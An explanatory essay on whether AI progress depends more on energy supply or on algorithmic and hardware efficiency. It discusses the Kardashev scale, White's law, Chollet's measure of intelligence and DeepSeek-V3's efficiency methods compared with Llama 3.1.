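# Does more energy mean more intelligence? Energy and algorithmic efficiency as limits on AI

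## Energy, computation and intelligence: what the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers that need electricity. By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts, according to *AI energy use*, a running collection of figures from the research group Epoch AI. New York State draws about as much at its peak. People disagree about how far progress in AI depends on this electricity. Some hold that intelligence grows with the energy supplied to it, so that progress depends on power stations and ultimately on the Sun. Others hold that the speed of progress depends mainly on better algorithms (the methods a computer follows to learn and to solve problems) and more efficient chips, and that energy is one input among several.

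Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power" (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk At Davos*). In February, SpaceDaily reported his view that Earth alone cannot meet AI's demand for electricity. Universe Today quotes his plan for a million solar-powered satellites working as data centres, which he calls a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that AI needs a breakthrough in energy. In *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Afifi-Sabet responds that memory, optical parts and the links between chips are also slowing the construction of data centres, but agrees that AI is unlikely to get far beyond today's level without sites that have power.

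Arguments of this kind tend to run three claims together:

1. All computation uses energy.
2. More energy brings more intelligence.
3. A superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain) would therefore seek vast amounts of energy.

Every computer in service uses energy, but this implies only that a machine without energy does no computing. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) notes that, in principle, logic that can run backwards has no minimum energy per operation and needs energy only for erasing bits and for speed. What energy achieves depends on the machine that uses it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot needs about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. A microwave oven uses more than that in ten seconds.

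More energy brings more intelligence only if the extra energy goes into computation, the computation goes into making a system more capable, and that use of computation still brings improvements. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, a company that doubles its electricity use to serve twice as many customers with the same model does not make the model more capable. And an engineer who finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation may get a better system from less electricity.

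Even if more energy produces more intelligence, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would seek vast amounts of energy. It would do so for that reason only if it had a use for more intelligence and no easier way to get it, such as improving its own algorithms. Conversely, a superintelligence that needed very little power to think, and gained little intelligence from more, might still want a great deal of energy to move matter.

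### Watts, operations and capability

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used or delivered, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour, the energy one watt delivers in an hour, is 3,600 joules. A data centre that "uses 100 megawatts" draws energy at that rate, and the total depends on how long it runs. Over 100 days, it would use 240 gigawatt-hours.

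AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting the numbers inside it against an enormous body of text and other data. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the model. Ostrovsky puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's answer at around 10¹⁴. On those figures, the training run took as much computation as a trillion answers, or about a thousand answers for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users.

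The final training run also accounts for only a small part of the computation used to develop a model. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives estimates (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), it took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. Much of the rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Figures for the energy used to make a model can therefore differ by a factor of four or more, depending on what is included.

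Intelligence has no unit, so researchers measure capability instead, meaning what a system can do on given tasks or on benchmarks. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems. Capability is an imperfect substitute for intelligence. A test has a maximum score, so a system that is still improving can seem to have stopped. The score may also depend on how long the system works on each problem, and this work, called inference, uses energy too. Even so, anyone can check a claim about capability, which isn't possible for intelligence in general.

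### The equation behind the dispute

The quantities fit together in one line:

> effective compute = power × time × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule of electricity (FLOP/J). Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of capability. The equation expresses it relative to the methods of a reference year, which have a value of 1. Multiplying power, time and hardware efficiency gives physical computation, the number of operations the chips carry out. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, roughly the number of operations the reference year's methods would have needed to reach the same capability.

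Suppose a cluster of machines draws 100 megawatts for 100 days and performs 10¹² FLOP per joule. A hundred megawatts is 10⁸ joules per second and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the cluster uses 8.64 × 10¹⁴ joules. It therefore performs about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some nine times Ostrovsky's round figure for a training run. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the same cluster would deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute with the same energy. With the old algorithms, reaching that number would require tripling either the power to 300 megawatts or the running time to 300 days.

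The figure of 10¹² FLOP/J comes from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma sets it below the peak ratings of Nvidia's recent chips (about 4 × 10¹² for the B200 in 16-bit training) because real work loses energy to memory, data movement, cooling and idle time. The figure suits the low-precision arithmetic of AI but little other computing. El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the world ranking through 2025, achieves about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J in 64-bit arithmetic, on Gurses's figures. Epoch AI found that the main AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so multiplying the whole building's power by the chip's own rating overstates the computing rate by a factor of two and a half.

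Effective compute is defined as physical computation times the algorithmic gain, so the equation is true by definition and does not settle the dispute. Only measurement can show whether capability rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute or levels off. The equation also does not show what resources a threefold gain in any factor would require, whether physics permits it, or whether finding better algorithms itself takes more computing power.

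Bigger models have used more electricity and have also been more capable, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the gain came from energy, because hardware and algorithms improved at the same time. While the power needed for frontier training doubled each year, hardware efficiency rose by roughly 40% a year, on Epoch AI's figures. As a result, according to Ostrovsky, reaching a given level of capability takes less and less energy, but developers more than use up the saving on larger models.

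### Past contribution and present shortage

A bakery had two ovens ten years ago and now has four. Over the same years, the baker worked out a method that gets six times as many loaves a day from each oven. Output has risen twelvefold, mostly because of the method. Because the factors multiply, the usual way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the method about 72% (log 6 ÷ log 12) and the ovens 28%. The baker now has orders for twice as many loaves and the money for four more ovens, but the building's wiring cannot support a fifth oven.

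The wiring is the bottleneck, meaning the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. None of the past ten years' growth is attributed to the wiring, but adding ovens, flour or staff would now add nothing to output. Another improvement in the method might get around this limit, but the past sixfold gain does not guarantee that there is one left to find.

In AI, too, electricity could limit the next advance even if algorithms have contributed more than electricity to every advance so far. Past gains from algorithms therefore don't by themselves refute Musk's prediction at Davos that chipmakers may soon produce more chips than there is power to run. "Power" in the equation means the power that working machines draw. A site draws 60 megawatts whether it has a 100-megawatt connection and 60 megawatts' worth of chips or a 60-megawatt connection and 100 megawatts'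 worth of chips. A new power line helps only at sites like the second, where chips are idle for lack of power.

People who describe an energy bottleneck often don't specify what is in short supply. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says that the world has enough energy overall but lacks "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time". Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, similarly argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. This kind of shortage can still delay AI, but it depends on grids and how fast utilities can extend them, so it is weak evidence that intelligence itself needs more energy.

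### The Kardashev scale

Musk's talk of harnessing the Sun's full power refers to a ranking of civilisations by the power they command, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964. Kardashev was estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) reproduces his definitions. A Type I civilisation has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and consumes about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II can harness the output of its star, for example with a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors around the star), and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy.

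Humanity was thus Type I in 1964, by definition. Later authors moved the line. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted finer steps, proposed 10¹⁶ watts for Type 1.0, 10¹⁷ for Type 1.1 and so on, and placed the civilisation of his day at about 0.7. The formula that now goes under his name is

> K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

with P in watts. World energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules), Gurses reports, which averages out at 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28; subtract 6, divide by 10, and humanity stands at about 0.73.

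| Type | Kardashev's figure (1964) | Figure in Sagan's formula | Formula's figure as a multiple of humanity's power in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W | about 530 |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W | about 5 × 10¹² |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W | about 5 × 10²² |

Type I has other definitions. Many writers take it to mean the sunlight that falls on a planet, though according to Gurses there is no known use of this definition before 1994. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) follows the engineer Robert Zubrin in defining it as full mastery of a planet's resources, which would make humanity very nearly Type I already. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) said that writers on the scale paid little attention to Kardashev's own words. *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022), on the same website, credited him with the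 figure of 10¹⁶ watts, as Sharma does.

The logarithmic scale is also easy to misread. Sharma describes humanity as three-quarters of the way to Type I, which is true of the exponents but badly misleading about the watts. Sharma calculates in the same paper that reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power as humanity uses now.

K measures only power. Ćirković stresses that Kardashev meant the scale as a practical guide to what astronomers might detect, and that it was not based on a deep theory of intelligence. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) treats this narrow focus as a limitation and sketches an alternative ranking by machine intelligence, in which a Type I civilisation has computers as intelligent as one person and a Type II civilisation has computers as intelligent as a planet's whole population.

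Gurses and Sharma each try to connect Kardashev's scale to computation. Gurses divides a civilisation's power by the energy it spends per operation, so a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency counts as much as a ten-billionfold gain in power. Sharma multiplies power by hardware efficiency and by the share of power that goes to computing. Gurses estimates that data centres took about 0.7% of humanity's primary energy in 2025, so computing could expand many times over by taking energy from other uses, without changing K. Neither formula has a term for algorithmic efficiency, so a civilisation that learned to do the same thinking with a tenth of the operations would not move up Kardashev's scale or either of the newer ones.

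## The case that more energy brings more intelligence

Two decades before Kardashev published his scale, the American anthropologist Leslie White had already tied the progress of civilisation to energy. White's law, which he published in 1943, holds that, other things being equal, culture advances as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools put that energy to work more efficiently. He wrote it as a formula:

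> C = E × T

E is the energy harnessed per person per year, T is the efficiency of the tools that use it, and C is the level of cultural development. The encyclopedia article *Culture and Energy Usage* credits White with the first full energy theory of culture in the social sciences.

Both sides of the present dispute about AI could cite this formula in support, because doubling T raises C as much as doubling E does. White nevertheless put energy first. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) quotes his 1949 restatement: "The energy factor is the primary and basic one". White thought tools merely served energy, because more energy leads to better tools and so ultimately drives improvements in efficiency too.

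That is a claim about cause and effect, which the formula doesn't establish. White's own history fits the opposite view about as well. He divided human development into five stages by source of energy: human muscle, domestic animals, crops, fossil fuels and nuclear power. Each stage after muscle required people to learn something, such as how to farm or how to build a reactor. Coal was in the ground throughout human history but drove no machinery until somebody built a steam engine. According to *Culture and Energy Usage*, supporters of energy theories themselves stress this problem of causality, asking whether a society can change the amount of energy it uses, and to what effect.

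White's two factors also appear in arguments about AI. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, by Maryam Cope for the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips and memory to networks and software. Cope calls this a rule of thumb, not a law of physics. Like White, she emphasizes energy even though her formula treats both factors alike. Her reason is that AI developers now lack power, so her argument is about the current bottleneck.

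### Musk, Altman and Anthropic

Musk also measures progress by energy, but by a civilisation's total power rather than White's energy per head. In a SpaceX discussion in June 2026, he called the power a civilisation harnesses one of the most objective measures of its progress (The Singju Post, 2026). He pointed out that humanity uses much less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, and that Earth intercepts only about half a billionth, most of which falls on water. His goal is a "microsol", a millionth of the Sun's output, or about 4 × 10²⁰ watts. That is some 20 million times the power humanity uses now and 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. This is why he said in February that "the only place you can really scale is space", as reported in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026).

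Musk is right that anyone who wants a noticeable share of the Sun's power has to collect it in space, whether or not SpaceX's orbital data centres succeed. But he assumes from the start that power measures progress, so his argument can't also show that power produces intelligence. He hopes eventually to launch a terawatt of AI computing a year, which he puts at twice the electricity consumption of the United States. He said "I don't know what it's going to think about" and suggested simulations.

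At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Altman said that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" and that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. Luccioni (2025) quotes the remark in *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* as typical of a Silicon Valley vision she opposes. The idea was already familiar in Washington, where a House committee had held a hearing titled "Converting Energy into Intelligence" a month earlier (Turk, *Testimony of David M. Turk*, 2025).

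The prediction makes sense if everything else that AI needs becomes cheap. If automated factories built chips and data centres at ever lower cost, electricity would make up most of the remaining cost. But the electricity cost of an answer depends on how much electricity the answer uses as well as on the price of electricity. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.6 watt-hours that Ostrovsky estimates for a chatbot's reply cost about six thousandths of a cent. A method that needed a tenth of the energy would cut that cost to a tenth, with no change in the price of electricity. So even if Altman is right, AI could become much cheaper without energy becoming cheaper.

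In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the more testable claim that public data and its own research show capabilities growing "predictably as the compute and energy used to train them scales in size". The company expected a single training run to use a two-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. With several companies competing, training the leading models in the United States would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, out of at least 50 gigawatts for American AI as a whole. Anthropic concedes that experts disagree about the exact figures. It also had a reason to stress the need for power, because it was asking the government for faster permits and grid connections.

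Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and how well it performs. Energy matters here only because, at a given hardware efficiency, more computation takes more electricity. If that efficiency doubled, training the same model would take half the energy. Anthropic's statement about "compute and energy" therefore supports the view that more computation brings more capability well, but it supports the view about energy only to the extent that chips don't improve.

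### Computation as organised energy

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, connects energy and intelligence more closely. In a 2022 discussion, he argued that computation literally is organised energy, and that intelligence is an efficient way of organising it towards a goal. Part of his case is economic. He estimates that energy accounts for about 0.1% of what a human worker costs. The energy for a machine that needed a thousand times as much as the worker to do the same job would then cost as much as the worker does in total. At ten thousand times, the energy would cost ten times as much as the worker, and nobody would use the machine.

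A critic replied that developers could still afford to waste electricity if that got them a better system sooner, because it was less than a tenth of the cost of computing. The critic added that a machine that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would also be useless, but that this doesn't mean AI depends on cheese. The comparison is a little unfair, since every computer uses electricity and none uses cheese, but it does show that a resource can limit what is possible without determining how fast AI improves. Cannell himself thought the main obstacle to the first human-level AI was knowledge, because more of the inefficiency lay in algorithms than in chips.

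Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, appeals to thermodynamics. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea the physicist Jeremy England has worked on. According to the *Notes*, matter reconfigures itself to extract energy from its surroundings, which helps it preserve and copy itself, and life emerged from this process. In a passage that Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reproduces, the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by embracing a thermodynamic bias towards "greater and smarter civilizations" that are better at extracting free energy, the part of energy that can do work.

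In 1922, Alfred Lotka tentatively proposed that evolution favours organisms that capture more energy. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this into the maximum power principle, under which the designs that prevail are those that take in the most power and use it well.

Even if all of this is true of living things, it supports only the claim that smarter civilisations capture more energy, not that capturing more energy makes them smarter. A forest captures more sunlight than the village beside it without being more intelligent. A natural tendency is also not in itself a reason to help it along. Rivers tend to flood, and people build embankments to prevent it. The accelerationists do add a possible feedback loop. If energy brings intelligence and intelligence brings energy, each increase could lead to another.

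### The argument in seven premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument. Put together from their statements, with the gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Thinking is computation, so a machine that performs the right operations can do whatever a mind does.
2. Computation takes energy, and at a given hardware efficiency twice the operations take twice the energy.
3. Hardware efficiency has a ceiling, and it won't rise fast enough to make more energy unnecessary.
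4. More computation makes a system more capable, and goes on doing so far beyond the human level.
5. Better algorithms add to the value of computation and don't replace it.
6. A more capable system is better at finding and capturing energy.
7. A smarter system will want more power.

Premises 1 to 5 lead to the conclusion that more energy brings more intelligence. The remaining two premises turn this conclusion into the loop that ends with a superintelligence around the Sun.

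Physics supports the claim that computation takes energy (2). It also limits the efficiency (3) of any machine that erases bits as it works, though not of the reversible logic that Gurses describes. How quickly engineers approach that limit is an empirical question. So is whether capability keeps rising with computation (4), whether better algorithms could replace more computation (5), and whether greater capability would bring in more energy (6), which depends partly on how fast anyone can build collectors.

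Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether thinking is computation (1), but the argument requires only the weaker, empirical claim that computation can produce capability. Existing AI systems show that it can, at least up to the level they have reached. The claim that a smarter system will want more power (7) is about motives, so facts about chips and power stations cannot establish it.

People who believe in algorithms usually attack premise 5, but defenders of the energy view have a better answer than they tend to give. Because the factors in effective compute multiply, a threefold gain in algorithms means every additional megawatt adds three times as much effective compute as before. If two companies have the same chips and methods, but one has 100 megawatts and the other has 200, the second still has twice the effective compute of the first after both adopt a better method. Methods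 also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, while a power connection serves one site. On this reasoning, someone can accept every gain from better algorithms and still expect whoever has the most electricity to lead.

This answer depends on the method spreading. If the smaller company finds a method three times as efficient and keeps it secret, it overtakes the larger one despite having half the power. A twofold lead in effective compute also matters only if it makes a noticeable difference to capability, so the argument still depends on premise 4.

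### Sharma's two billion brains

How much thinking could a civilisation's energy support? Sharma converts the computing rate that a supply of power allows into a number of human brains, by dividing it by an estimate of how fast one brain computes. For all the power humanity uses today, the sum is

> 2 × 10¹³ W × 10¹² FLOP/J ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain = 2 × 10⁹ brain-equivalents

If all the energy people now use powered AI chips instead, the chips could perform about as many operations as two billion human brains, a quarter of the world's population. At the same rate, a Type I civilisation could match a trillion brains, and one that used the Sun's entire output could match 3.8 × 10²². Each terawatt of computing that Musk hopes to launch would add the equivalent of 100 million brains.

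Actual computing is far below this ceiling. Sharma takes the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2024, subtracts cooling and other overheads, and assumes that 5% to 30% of the rest went to AI. That gives roughly 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its result is less precise than it looks. Estimates of the brain's computing rate run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and that range alone could put the result anywhere from 200 million to 20 billion brain-equivalents. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30 to 100 in either direction, and uses the brain-equivalent as a yardstick, without claiming that this much computation would reproduce a human mind.

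The calculation also assumes a fixed hardware efficiency. The total can then grow only with power, so the calculation cannot show that power matters more than efficiency. Supplying one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people would take five times humanity's present power at 10¹² FLOP/J, half its present power at 10¹³, and 5% at 10¹⁴. Sharma declines to say whether energy or efficiency will be the limit in the long run, but ends the paper with the intuition that it is "energy and politics, not silicon".

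The paper's projection of training runs supports the energy view more strongly. In Sharma's fit to twelve leading models since 2012, the computation in a training run grew about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continues for nine years from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, a run in 2035 would take about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 10¹² FLOP/J, that run would need 4% of the energy humanity used in 2025 and would draw 2.8 terawatts for 100 days. If hardware efficiency instead keeps rising by the 40% a year that Epoch AI found, it would be about 21 times as high by 2035. The run would still draw about 135 gigawatts, more than four times what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025.

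So a developer who wants to maintain the historical growth in computation will need far more power, even with much better chips. A projection of computation can't show whether a more intelligent system requires that growth.

### Copies, speed and quality

Even a reliable count of brain-equivalents would not show what kind of intelligence the computation would produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, with abilities that a human mind would lack at any speed.

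With more energy, and the chips to use it, more copies of a model can run at once. For work that divides into separate pieces, such as testing chemical compounds, twice as many copies get about twice as much done. The gain is smaller when copies must work together, because some of their effort goes to coordination.

Faster thought also takes more power. Doing the same operations in a tenth of the time takes the same energy but ten times the power, provided that the machine can run that fast. Cannell doubted that ordinary AI chips could go much faster. He estimated in 2022 that an artificial network as large as a brain would need about a thousand GPUs to hold it, and that this cluster would run about a thousand copies at roughly human speed, using about a kilowatt per copy. A million GPUs would run a million copies, but they wouldn't run one mind a thousand times as fast. He thought that would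 require chips of a different design, with memory and computation in the same place. If he is right, more electricity won't make AI think much faster until engineers have designed such chips.

It is harder to use energy to get better thinking than to get more of it. One way is to train a larger model. Another is to have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, which can produce better answers if there is a way to tell which attempt is best. For example, a thousand copies that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem will find a proof about 63% of the time, and a program can check it. More copies of the same model don't help if none has any chance of finding the proof. There may also be no such check for some tasks, such as choosing a promising research question, and combining a thousand poor judgments doesn't necessarily produce a good one.

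If the number of copies doubles along with the electricity, total power doubles but the energy behind each copy stays the same. That would count as an advance by Musk's measure but not by White's, which is energy per head. Musk's terawatts and Sharma's brain-equivalents show how much thinking a supply of energy could run. Only Anthropic's statement bears on how good the thinking is, because it concerns training. Whether it is right depends on how much of the improvement in AI came from additional computation.

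## The case that better algorithms matter more than energy

People who put algorithms first dispute that the amount of energy or computation a system uses shows how intelligent it is, though they can accept that all computation uses energy. The most radical version of this view includes efficiency in the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". On this definition, a system that has to consume more than another to acquire the same skill is less intelligent, and giving it more to consume doesn't change that.

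Chollet's reason was that developers can buy skill. If they know the task in advance, they can build in the answers or supply unlimited practice. A chess program with millions of stored games may beat someone who took up chess last month, but the person could learn a different game next week and the program couldn't. For a single task, his measure comes down to

> skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

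Priors are the information about the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest answer to the practice examples. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game that is equally difficult for both. Each starts with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7. Dividing by priors plus experience means dividing by 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent at this task. Chollet averages such results over many tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones.

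The formula does not include energy. Chollet lists energy and computation only as factors that someone might add, though he notes that a system that uses information well often saves energy too. But a program can learn from very little information and still use a lot of electricity, for example if it sees three examples of a puzzle and then tries a billion possible rules until one fits.

Some later proposals do count energy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the gain in competence by a combined total of the data, energy, development and time used. Adding joules to training examples requires an exchange rate, and the choice of rate may determine which of two systems scores higher. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) divides the useful structure a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning. A model that has stopped learning scores zero, which the paper interprets as zero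 efficiency at acquiring structure, "not zero intelligence". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) instead compares learners as if all had unlimited data and computing power, which removes energy from the comparison.

### Efficiency and reach

Suppose one chess player reaches club standard in 50 games and never improves, while another needs 50,000 games to reach that level but keeps playing and becomes world champion. The first player learned a thousand times as efficiently up to club standard, but we can't compare their efficiency at championship standard because the first player never reached it.

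Chollet compares the efficiency of two systems only at a level of skill that both can reach. He treats the highest skill a system can attain (its potential) and the range of tasks it can learn (its scope) as separate properties. Superintelligence, as people usually define it, is about potential and scope. A machine that learned wastefully but became far better than any human at nearly everything would still be a superintelligence, and its owners might think it was worth the electricity. So Chollet's definition of intelligence cannot show that energy is unimportant for reaching superintelligence.

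It does show that consumption is the wrong measure of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same title as Chollet's paper, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, which seems about right. Chollet wanted a measure that researchers could use, and did not claim to have found the one true definition. He built the ARC-AGI puzzles on his measure, and they are meant to be easy for people and to resist memorisation and brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

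### A method needs no power station

The practical case for better algorithms doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. A method that halved the computation behind every answer would let the world's AI data centres give twice as many answers with the machines they already have. Based on figures for the end of 2025, doing the same by building more data centres would require another 30 gigawatts of machines, along with the power lines and generators to run them. Once the research was paid for, the method would cost almost nothing to copy, and its value would grow each year as companies installed more machines.

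How quickly a method reaches existing machines depends on what it changes. A developer can round off the numbers in a finished model and start using the smaller version immediately. A new design usually means training a new model, and some methods need chips that support them. But training a model takes months, while building a power station usually takes years.

Algorithms are valuable to the field as a whole because they spread quickly, and one discovery improves every data centre that adopts it. The last section argued that because methods spread, whoever has the most electricity still leads, but that argument is about which company is ahead.

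### How algorithms save joules

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A developer can save energy by using fewer parameters or tokens, by using less energy per operation, or by moving less data in and out of memory. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did most of these in V3, released in December 2024. Stronger models have long since overtaken V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the arithmetic.

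**Mixture of experts.** An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In most layers of V3, a small routing component scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the best eight. Another expert handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token.

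A mixture-of-experts model works only if the router spreads tokens across the experts. If it keeps choosing the same few, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this by adjusting the router's scores after each training step, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones. The mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory, because every expert must stay loaded in case the router chooses it next. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a model of DeepSeek-V3's size takes up more than 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it has to be spread over many chips.

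Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so when a group of numbers shares one scale, a single very large number can cause most of the others to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale and kept sensitive steps, such as the routing of tokens to experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

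An 8-bit operation still counts as one operation, so the saving from using fewer bits counts as hardware efficiency in the equation for effective compute, even though it took a new method to achieve. This saving is also limited, because the number of bits can be halved only three more times before reaching one.

**A smaller attention cache.** While a model produces text, it stores numbers for every earlier token in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and fetching it from memory takes time and energy. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the text length beyond which the chips move more data for the cache than for the model's parameters. V3 compresses the cache to 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for conventional attention with the same dimensions. For a text of 128,000 tokens,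 the longest V3 accepts, the cache takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of about 510. *FengHuang* gives a lower estimate of the saving from this kind of compression, up to tenfold, and predicts that longer texts will push memory use up again.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the teacher. The small model may then do nearly as well on the same kinds of task with a fraction of the computation per answer. DeepSeek used a variant of this to improve V3's reasoning while controlling the length of its answers. The teacher was a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which works through a problem at length before answering. Somebody must train the teacher first, so distillation mainly reduces the computation needed to use an existing level of capability, and does less to explain how developers reach a new one.

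Developers can get a better model from the same amount of computation by choosing the right ratio of model size to training data. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, although the two took about the same computation to train. Developers had been making their models too big for their data. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter of Gopher's computation for each answer, so a company that expects many users may train a still smaller model on still more text.

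### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

*Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released five months before V3. The scores below come from DeepSeek's own tests of the two base models, which had not yet been trained to be useful as assistants.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
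| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 16,000 Nvidia H100 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.8 million |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual recall) | 40.0 | 41.5 |

V3 took about an eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama and did as well or better on most of the tests. MacCarthy and Klaus treat GPU-hours as a rough guide to electricity use. The chips used for both models have a maximum rating of about 700 watts, so the GPUs themselves would have used no more than 2 gigawatt-hours for V3 and 22 for Llama.

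Most of the saving seems to have come from the mixture of experts. Llama uses 10.9 times as many parameters per token as V3, was trained on almost the same number of tokens, and took 11.0 times as many GPU-hours. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, each GPU did about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for both models. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic should have made its chips faster than Meta's. But Nvidia had restricted the links between H800s to comply with American export rules, and sending tokens to experts on different machines creates a lot of traffic. DeepSeek reports that communication would have taken about as long as computation if its engineers had not run the two at the same time. The lower precision and careful engineering presumably kept V3 from losing the advantage of its design.

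DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so it includes no salaries. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the final run took less than a quarter of DeepSeek's research computing, as it did at the three companies in Ostrovsky's estimates, developing V3 took more than 11 million GPU-hours. The report's figures also have no entry for training the R1 model that served as a teacher. Nobody, then, could have started from nothing and produced V3 for $5.6 million. The comparison with Llama still holds, because Meta's 30.8 million hours are also for training one model.

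V3 also did not represent five months of progress, because the mixture-of-experts design was already public when Meta chose a dense one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral was using one in its Mixtral model by January 2024. Meta and DeepSeek also trained on different text. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming compared with its previous model, which may account for some of V3's lead in those subjects.

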